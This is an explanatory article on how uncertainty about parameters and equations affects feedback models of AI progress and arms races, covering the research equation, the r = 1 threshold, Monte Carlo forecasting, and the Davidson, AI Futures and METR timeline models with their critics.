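# Parameter uncertainty in feedback models of AI progress and AI arms races

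## What a feedback model of AI progress is, and where uncertainty enters

A feedback model of AI progress is a set of equations in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Some also include rival developers who react to one another, and some include the effort developers put into making their systems safe. Economists and forecasters use these models to estimate when AI could take over AI research, how fast progress would be after that, and what effect a pause or a limit on risk would have.

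In 1965, before there were formal models of the idea, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that this outcome is not certain, because ideas may become harder to find as AI improves, or some other input to research, such as chips, may run short. Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on the sizes of these effects, and there is little evidence about them.

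### Stocks, flows and loops

Much of the vocabulary comes from system dynamics, a method for simulating systems that change over time. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines a stock as a quantity that accumulates and a flow as the movement into or out of it. For example, know-how about training AI is a stock, and the discoveries that researchers add to it each month are a flow. A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start and either reinforces or counteracts a change. A delay is the time between a cause and its effect.

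A simple model of AI progress, with safety and a rival attached, looks like this:

- AI capability → faster research → more know-how → higher AI capability (a reinforcing loop)
- more know-how → harder remaining problems → slower research → less new know-how (a counteracting loop)
- safety research → more safety knowledge → less danger at every later level of capability
- a rival close behind → less time that the leader can afford to spend on safety

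Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model with all of these parts except the counteracting loop. A leading AI lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability rises from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In Gan's scenario, an AI system at the top of that scale does research ten times as fast as one at the bottom, on the same chips. Safety knowledge is a second stock, which lowers the danger of every later system. The model represents the rival only by how long the leader can delay before the rival catches up, which is about a year. Other modellers let the rival respond to what the leader does, which adds another loop.

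These parts interact in ways that are hard to follow without a model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same framework, gives an example. A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at each level, and every month with a dangerous system in use carries some risk. Whether slowing down helps depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides.

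Delays also matter, because a better AI system cannot help with research until someone has trained it, which can take months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time". Many models leave it out, so each improvement speeds up research immediately.

### The research equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

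dA/dt = θ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much training compute (computing power) to reach a given capability. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. L is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The parallelism exponent λ measures how much faster discoveries come when research effort rises. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make them only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its role plainer:

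growth rate of A = θ L^λ A^(−β)

With β = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. For any β above zero, the growth rate keeps falling as A rises if the research staff is fixed. Steady growth then requires ever more researchers, and AI companies have been adding them quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

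The loop closes once AI does the research. Suppose that AI systems supply all of the effort and run on a fixed stock of chips, C. If each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, then L = CA. Putting this into the research equation, as Ord does, gives

dA/dt = θ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

or, more compactly, dA/dt = kA^r, where k = θC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Efficiency now raises its own rate of increase in two ways. It adds researchers, which contributes λ to the exponent, and it uses up the easier ideas, which takes β away.

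The step L = CA is a strong assumption. A measures the compute needed to *train* a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to *run* one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates, but the equation doesn't guarantee this. Ord points out that the substitution describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no increase in how clever each AI researcher is, so he treats it as something of a lower bound.

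### The boundary at r = 1

Eth and Davidson illustrate the competition between the two effects with a toy model and invented numbers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, later ones are shorter still, and progress mathematically becomes infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates whenever difficulty less than doubles with each doubling of the workforce.

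In the equation, that dividing line is r = 1. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much A's growth depends on where r falls relative to 1. The three columns differ only in r. In each, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year (k = 1).

| Years elapsed | A when r = 0.9 | A when r = 1 | A when r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
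| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | no finite value |

At r = 0.9 the growth rate falls to 67 percent a year by year five and 50 percent by year ten. At r = 1 it stays at 100 percent. At r = 1.1 it reaches 200 percent by year five and 1,000 percent by year nine, and A goes to infinity at year ten. The outer columns use the formula A = (1 + (1−r)kt)^(1/(1−r)), which goes to infinity at t = 1/((r−1)k) whenever r is above 1.

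After one year, the three paths are within about 11 percent of one another. Published measurements of algorithmic progress often disagree by more than that, so an observer at that point probably could not tell which path the world was on.

Ord uses the word "singularity" only to mean a vertical asymptote, and doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite, since physical limits or some effect missing from the equation would prevent that. In practice, r > 1 means that progress keeps speeding up even with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Progress can still be fast when r < 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 percent longer, yet AI software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

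Because r = 1 + λ − β, r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when the ratio λ/β is above 1. That ratio is the *return to research*. Eth and Davidson use r for this ratio, which is a different quantity from the r here, though both have their threshold at 1. They cite an estimate for computer vision by the research group Epoch AI, with a median of 1.4 and a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing and runaway growth.

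### Where the uncertainty enters

*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers in the equations, such as λ and β. Some of it comes from noisy measurements and some from missing ones. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what share of AI companies' research budgets goes to running AI models as researchers.

*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the equations themselves. Efficiency gains may not turn into extra AI researchers one for one. Research may also need experiments, so that a lab with a million AI researchers but too few chips would get little out of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on compute and on training data as things that may slow the loop. Or growth may not follow a power of A, in which case the sharp threshold at r = 1 may be partly an artifact of the formula.

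Modellers can often turn uncertainty about a model's structure into a parameter. For example, a modeller unsure whether AI labour can make up for scarce chips can add an elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one research input can replace another. This makes the uncertainty explicit but adds another number to estimate, and models grow large this way.

Modellers usually carry parameter uncertainty through to a forecast with *Monte Carlo simulation*, which means running the model many times, each time with parameter values drawn at random from stated ranges. If r in the invented example could be anything between 0.9 and 1.1 with equal probability, A would be below about 8,100 after nine years in half of the runs. The average across all runs would be in the tens of millions, because a few runs near r = 1.1 would produce far larger values than the rest. Reporting the median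 would therefore give a very different impression of the simulation than reporting the average.

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much a model's output changes when its parameters change. In the example, doubling k moves the asymptote at r = 1.1 from year ten to year five, but no value of k turns slowing growth into runaway growth. Since k depends on the stock of chips, a larger fixed stock speeds up growth without changing the shape of the curve. A small change in r does change the shape, which is unusual in system dynamics. Breierova and Choudhari (1996), in *An Introduction to Sensitivity Analysis*, vary the parameters of a simulated lemonade stand and find that its stock of lemonade always settles down in the same general way. They conclude that a system's structure mostly determines its kind of behaviour and that individual parameter values usually have a small influence, "but with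 exceptions".

More data would not remove every doubt. *Identifiability* is the question of whether the available kind of data could single out one value of a parameter, however much of it there were. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the research equation implies that

growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ/β

Steady-growth data therefore reveal only the ratio of the two exponents. Take two invented cases, λ = 0.6 with β = 0.5, and λ = 0.3 with β = 0.25. Both have a return to research of 1.2, so steady-growth data could not distinguish them. But r is 1.1 in the first case and 1.05 in the second, and if growth starts at 100 percent a year in both, the asymptote arrives after ten years in the first and twenty in the second. Steady-growth data can show which side of the boundary the world is on, but not how fast progress would be once AI did the research.

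A decision-maker may care less about any of these outputs than about the *policy ranking*, the order in which a model ranks the available options. One unmeasured number can affect this ranking, as Gan's scenario shows. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under about 1 percent and finish development within 30 months, before a rival catches up. If the lab puts all of its compute into safety research, building enough protection takes at least 17.2 months. That figure depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, so Gan fitted it to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the true productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value, no policy can meet both goals, and the regulator has to choose between more risk and more delay.

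### Four views and three disputes

Some modellers respond to this uncertainty by simulating as much of the process as they can and putting a probability range on every parameter. The leading example is *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best humans at nearly everything. Others keep the model small. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures model and built an alternative with eight, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

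Cunningham and colleagues would focus on measuring one threshold, a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that they can check against data as AI improves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a related condition for an economy with many kinds of research. Other researchers use models only to study causes: which feedback loops exist, what would make one dominate, and what a forecast has left out. Ord comes close to this approach, examining what would have to be true for each kind of growth without giving dates.

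Three disputes divide these camps. One is about how much the evidence can establish. Measuring a threshold is a good plan only if past growth, experiments and company records can show which side of it the world is on. The computer-vision evidence could not show this, because its range of 0.8 to 2.4 was too wide.

Another question is whether the choice of equations matters more than the parameter values. A Monte Carlo simulation can cover every plausible value of λ and β and still miss the true outcome if the research equation is wrong, so anyone who thinks the main uncertainty is in the equations will put little trust in the width of its forecast range.

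The remaining dispute is about policy advice. A government choosing between a pause and a spending rule may not need to know r if the same option is better at every plausible value. If the ranking changes within the plausible range, as it could with the productivity of safety research, the government needs either better evidence on that parameter or a policy that works tolerably well whether the parameter is above or below the point where the ranking changes.

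## The case for large simulations with a probability range on every parameter

A forecast of when AI will take over AI research depends on dozens of quantities, few of which anyone has measured well. A forecaster who only names a year has still made guesses about them, but nobody else can see those guesses. Modelers who build large simulations write their guesses down as a probability range on every uncertain parameter, then use Monte Carlo simulation to find out what the ranges imply together. A reader who thinks one range is wrong can change it and run the model again.

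The AI Futures Project, which built the AI Futures Model, also favors modeling because people find it hard to combine many considerations in their heads, and a model helps them see which arguments deserve the most attention. The group thinks that extrapolating quantitative trends has a better record than intuition alone. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, which looks good today compared with other forecasts from that time. But Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 and predicted 2010, then revised his forecast to 2040 in 1999. Expert intuition is unstable too. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

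The case for these simulations doesn't require complete trust in their output. The group acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

### The Full Takeoff Model

An influential early simulation of this kind was the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson described in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson used it to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. The 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might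 already have transformed the economy.

Davidson treats the answer as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that developers need to train the more capable system. The speed is how fast the effective compute in the largest training run grows, and it has three sources:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three multiply, their growth rates add. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets all help to cross the same gap.

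Davidson's best guess was that the gap is a factor of 10,000, though anything from 10 to 100 million seemed plausible. Evidence from biology and machine learning informed this guess only weakly. The report then builds up the speed in steps, which makes it possible to see what each assumption contributes:

- With human investment alone, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first. It slows to about 2.5-fold once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's chips that they use for the largest run. Crossing the gap takes about 8 years.
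- A more careful treatment of human investment, with extra bottlenecks, raises this to about 12 years.
- Adding automation lowers it to about 5 years. AI speeds up research on algorithms and chips, and it also raises economic output, some of which pays for larger training runs.
- Drawing the parameters at random, in place of using the best guess for each, lowers the median to about 3 years.

The feedback loop therefore accounts for most of the effect, but the last step matters too. A model's median output can differ substantially from its output at the modeller's best guesses, even though both are based on the same beliefs. One reason here is that some combinations of parameter values are impossible. Another is that the random draws include cases where AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

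Davidson took the distribution for the compute needed to train human-level AI from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated it by comparison with the human brain. Other ranges, such as the one for the gap, were Davidson's own. Epoch AI coded the model and drew 10,000 samples of its parameter values (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). It also ran a variant with a more aggressive distribution for training requirements.

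The table below shows the number of years between the 20 percent and 100 percent milestones for tasks in the general economy. The last column gives Davidson's personal estimate after looking at the simulation.

| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

Davidson widened the range by eye, mainly because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden jump in capability and ignores the time it takes to train and deploy new systems. The first omission makes very short transitions too rare in the simulation, and the second makes long ones too rare.

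The runs that took less than a year mostly had a small gap and plenty of room to raise the share of the world's chips in the largest training run. In other fast runs, AI had already automated much of AI research when the measured period began. Several of these factors depend on how hard it is to build human-level AI. If it is easy, the gap is smaller and developers cross it faster. Epoch AI also ranked the parameters by importance, but it calls that sensitivity analysis superficial, so this account is better read as an explanation of the fast runs than as a full ranking of the parameters.

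The model also predicts when human-level AI will arrive. Davidson's report gives a median of 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 of the biological anchors report. The AI Futures Project gives the original prediction, with Davidson's settings, as 2040. The discrepancy may come from comparing a single run with the median of many. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and when forecasters put the observed growth into the model, the median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses John Crox's 2025 report card on the model, which uses Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

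Defenders of large simulations think a model should fail this way. The inputs were visible, so critics could find the wrong ones, replace them and get a new answer from the same equations. Still, anyone who planned around the original date was relying on two growth rates that turned out to be too low.

Epoch AI later built GATE, which puts the same kind of loop inside a model of the whole economy. Davidson's model assumes a pace at which human investment rises. In GATE, investment is a choice made within the model between consuming output now and putting it into chips and AI research, which would raise output later. Expected gains from automation can therefore attract investment, which brings automation forward. At GATE's median parameter values, human-level AI arrives in 2034.

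### The AI Futures Model: automated coding

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, keeps effective compute but drops the comparison with the brain. Its authors think AI systems' measured performance is now a better guide to how much effective compute the remaining milestones require. The model uses the same equations in all three of its stages, but different effects dominate in each.

The first stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version estimated when this would happen by extrapolating METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can finish at a given success rate. The authors had to guess how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. They also allowed for slower growth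 in chips and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for the trend steepening independently of these factors.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledges large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend should steepen, and the dates depend heavily on the answer, which is also one of METR's complaints. The update adds two other ways of dating the milestone and uses a weighted mixture of all three.

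They give the most weight to coding uplift. In its simplest form the method has three parameters, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, chose these medians for them:

- AI currently makes software engineers at the leading companies 2 times as productive.
- The gain, which is uplift minus 1, doubles every 5 months.
- Coding is fully automated when uplift reaches 20.

The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028. The date depends more on current uplift than on the final threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. But if current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, the gain would have to rise from 0.04 to 19, and the date would be nearly two years later, in the spring of 2030.

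The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The method extends this relationship and relies on a guess of how much revenue a company would have when it first automated coding. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

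All three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, because he had chosen the parameters without working out what they implied. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but less than three independent measurements would provide. The same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, and Eli Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he settled his own uplift parameters. The authors say they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

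### Research judgement and what follows

Besides writing code, AI research involves deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste". The second stage lasts until a "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives. By then, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

How long this takes depends partly on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated and how quickly it improves after that. It also depends on how much research as a whole speeds up when coding gets faster. A shortage of chips would limit that speedup.

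The third stage covers progress after AI has taken over the research entirely. More coding ability matters less and less here, because experiments need chips. In the model's fastest runs, improvements in research taste alone keep progress accelerating, because AI that gets more out of each experiment produces AI that gets still more out of the next. This depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Extra AI researchers compete with rising difficulty in the same way in the research equation, but this model also includes improvements in the researchers' ability, which Ord's version leaves out.

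In some runs, AI goes from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more chips. The August version made very fast runs less common by simulating the training of the leading AI system, which adds a delay that many models leave out.

### Which inputs rest on data

The table lists some of the main inputs to the August 2026 version. Each value is one author's median, marked K for Kokotajlo, L for Lifland or H for Brendan Halstead.

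| Input | Median value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current growth in AI capability | 15 index points a year | Benchmark results |
| Current coding uplift | 2 (K) | Judgement between a METR study (1.04 to 1.2), a survey of Anthropic staff (4) and other estimates |
| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | 5 months (K) | Staff surveys, lengthened by judgement |
| Uplift at full automation of coding | 20 (K) | Judgement, informed by the full model |
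| Current growth in the leading company's revenue | 5- to 7-fold a year | Recent tenfold growth at Anthropic, lowered by judgement |
| Rate at which AI's research taste improves | 2.3 (L), 2.69 (H), 3 (K) | Judgement, informed for L and H by an early evaluation |
| Advantage of a top researcher over a median one in research taste | 4 (L), 4.35 (H), 4 (K) | Judgement, informed for L and H by the same evaluation |

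Even the inputs backed by data needed considerable interpretation. According to surveys of Anthropic's staff, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. This doubling time was lengthened to about 3.5 months because the newer AI system was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

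The inputs to the later stages have the least evidence behind them. One of these, how quickly research taste improves, is the biggest source of disagreement between Lifland and Kokotajlo about progress after automated coding, according to the AI Futures Project's comparison of their forecasts. Kokotajlo has also said that he trusts the model less for the speed of takeoff than for its start date.

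### Adjusting the output by hand

None of the authors uses the model's output unchanged. In December 2025 the model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding with Lifland's parameters. He moved it to mid 2032 because he was worried about undiscovered mistakes and about shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. For the period after automated coding, he adjusted toward faster progress, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

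With Halstead's parameters, the August version gave a 70 percent chance of automated coding by January 2030. Halstead thought that was too confident and used 60 percent. Halstead also adjusted individual runs. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, Halstead chose at random whether to cap the length of the later stages at two, five or ten years or leave it unlimited. To allow for research steps that can't be hurried, Halstead gave each run a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum.

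The adjustments are public, with their sizes and reasons, so other people can check them against what happens. Critics could still object that a forecaster who moves the answer by a year and a half didn't need the simulation. Lifland had made such an adjustment once before, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone and he moved the forecast to 2030. He later judged that 2030 looked more accurate, and he thought this justified lengthening the forecast again.

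### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, and the August revision brought the group's forecasts forward only slightly. Starting in August, the group also stated that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

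In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Achieving that takes much more than making staff 1.7 times as productive. If the parallelism exponent were 0.5, a value invented for illustration, a lab would need about 2.9 times as much research effort to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

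Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4 percent even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the authors' distributions. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, so a single surprise doesn't show that the ranges were wrong. But the authors treat it as a failure of the model and have been looking for the cause in both the parameters and the equations. They have not reached a firm conclusion.

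In the meantime they kept the model and discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the median moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than most of the remaining runs had. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

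One advantage of having thousands of runs is that researchers can filter them against new evidence without choosing new parameters. Filtering is less reliable when the evidence is this surprising, because the runs that survive come from the edges of the original ranges, which the authors probably thought about less than the middle. If the equations are wrong, some of those runs may also match the evidence for the wrong reasons.

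The evidence is disputed. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce their estimate, but the company redacted the most important data. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

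More data won't necessarily narrow the ranges. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence should reduce the uncertainty about when automated coding will arrive, the AI Futures Project team replied that on average it should. But if progress disappoints, the uncertainty could grow, because the remaining probability would spread over more distant years, when the supply of chips and research staff will probably be growing more slowly.

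### Drawing linked parameters independently

To run a Monte Carlo simulation properly, the modeller needs a probability range for each parameter and must also decide which values are likely to occur together. The simplest choice is to draw every parameter independently, but this can produce combinations that the evidence rules out.

The two invented cases that fit steady-growth data equally well are an example. Suppose that λ is either 0.3 or 0.6, that β is either 0.25 or 0.5, and that past growth shows that λ/β is 1.2. As before, AI does all the research and growth starts at 100 percent a year. Independent draws of λ and β would produce each of these four rows equally often.

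| λ | β | λ/β | r = 1 + λ − β | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | Infinite after 20 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Infinite after 10 years |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Growth slows |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 1.35 | Infinite after 2.9 years |

Only the first two rows fit the evidence. If a forecaster drew each parameter independently, half of the runs would contradict the evidence, and the forecaster would report a 25 percent chance of slowing growth, which the data had already ruled out.

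In this case independence makes the forecast too wide, but it can also make a forecast too narrow. If two parameters both speed up progress and tend to be high together, independent draws will too rarely make both high at once. The level and growth rate of coding uplift may be linked in this way. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, and by more each year, then the estimate of current uplift is too high and the estimated doubling time is too short. Correcting both errors would move the forecast date for automated coding back further than correcting either one. If the staff's bias has stayed constant, the doubling time is roughly right and only the starting level needs correcting.

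Modellers can deal with this in several ways. They can rule out impossible combinations. In Davidson's model, if human-level AI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, the effective compute gap between automating 20 and 100 percent of tasks can't be a factor of 10,000. This limit lowered the median gap in the simulation from 10,000 to about 2,000 and shortened the median transition from about five years to about four. Modellers can also calculate one parameter from others. The August version of the AI Futures Model uses current uplift and its growth rate to calculate the capability needed for full automation, which earlier versions set separately. Filtering the runs against new evidence has a similar effect. The runs that matched METR's estimate in November usually also had better research taste in September 2026, although nobody had specified that link.

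These methods only handle links between parameters that somebody has noticed or that show up in the data. The 33 parameters that METR counted in the AI Futures Model form 528 pairs. Most of those pairs probably have no important connection, but nobody has the data to check them all.

### Ranges that come from a few people

The other weakness is that the ranges mostly record what a few people believe. One person chose many of the values in the Full Takeoff Model, and three colleagues supplied those in the August version of the AI Futures Model. Running such a model 10,000 times shows precisely what their beliefs imply, but it doesn't test them.

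The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a physicist, made a strong version of this objection to the group's earlier model. Titotal argued that a model should have either a solid conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, saying it would probably also be shaky and would only encourage overconfidence, and argued that decision-makers should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

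*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the modelers never told anyone to trust the model completely and that they use other evidence themselves. They also publish separate parameters for each author, so readers can see where they differ and how much that matters. This helps, although three people who work together and defer to one another's judgement will probably disagree less than three strangers would. Outside measurements help more. When P-Zero Research, an outside group, evaluated AI systems' research taste in 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast it improves from 2.1 to 2.3.

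Titotal's objection is harder to answer when someone treats the simulation's percentages as measured frequencies. The August ranges gave less than a 4 percent chance to something that, if METR is right, was true by November. An insurer or government that ignored everything below 5 percent would not have planned for it. It is safer to use such a model for sensitivity analysis, to find which disputed inputs change the decision, because that doesn't require the modelers to have judged their own uncertainty correctly.

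## The case for models with few parameters

Changing a single parameter in the original AI Futures Model could move its forecast for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought a forecast shouldn't depend so heavily on something so hard to measure, so he built the eight-parameter model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

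Kwa accepts that a more complex model can be more accurate, but it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions, harder to understand and more prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data that won't repeat. Mistakes are also harder to spot. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group's previous model in effect set the difficulty exponent β to zero without the modellers realising. Correcting this, along with an overestimate of how much partial automation speeds up research, made their forecast about two years later.

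### Time horizon and the 21-year range

Kwa co-wrote the 2025 paper that defined time horizon. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI system, which succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to these results to find the task length at which the AI system succeeds half the time. A time horizon is therefore measured in a person's working time, not the AI system's. The AI Futures Model used a stricter version, which requires an 80 percent success rate.

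The parameter that worried Kwa describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder to achieve than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI needs 15 more doublings before it can take over coding and that the next one takes four months. If they all take four months, the wait is 5 years. If each takes 10 percent less time than the last, the wait is about 2.7 years, and the time horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 years. If each takes 5 percent more, the wait is 7.2 years. The AI Futures Model measures the doublings in effective compute instead of months. This widens the gaps between these waits, because growth in chips and staff slows down in the model.

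The AI Futures Project had a theoretical reason to expect each doubling to be easier than the last. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which cannot happen with steady doubling. How much this assumption changes the forecast depends on the other parameters. With Kokotajlo's values, switching to steady doubling delayed automated coding by five years, to 2034, but also using the shorter doubling time of recent years brought it back to 2030.

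Past measurements are too imprecise to settle the matter. METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and estimated that the resulting error was often a factor of two in either direction. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours because the system could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. That range spans almost four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent pace.

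Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend could seem to speed up or slow down just because AI was passing through a range of task lengths where progress is easy or hard. Time horizons also depend on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities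 relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project cut Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one. These changes were among the main reasons for the earlier dates in that quarter's forecast update.

### Two equations

Kwa's model drops time horizon. It tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, and the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f:

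dA/dt = (L / (1−f))^α C^ζ A^(1−β)

f / (1−f) = (CA / E)^v

The first splits research effort in the research equation into human labour, L, and computing power, C, and multiplies the two in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents α and ζ play the same role for labour and computing power, respectively, as the parallelism exponent λ plays for research effort as a whole. A one percent rise in labour therefore always raises progress by α percent, however many chips there are.

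The model divides by 1−f because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half of all tasks, the same staff can put twice as many people on each remaining task, and when it can do 90 percent, ten times as many. Kwa assumes that automated tasks never hold up the others, and that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another.

The second equation gives the level of automation, f, as a function of effective compute, CA. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. f follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve in the logarithm of effective compute and approaches 100 percent without reaching it. Going from 50 to 73 percent requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), so a high 1/v means slow automation.

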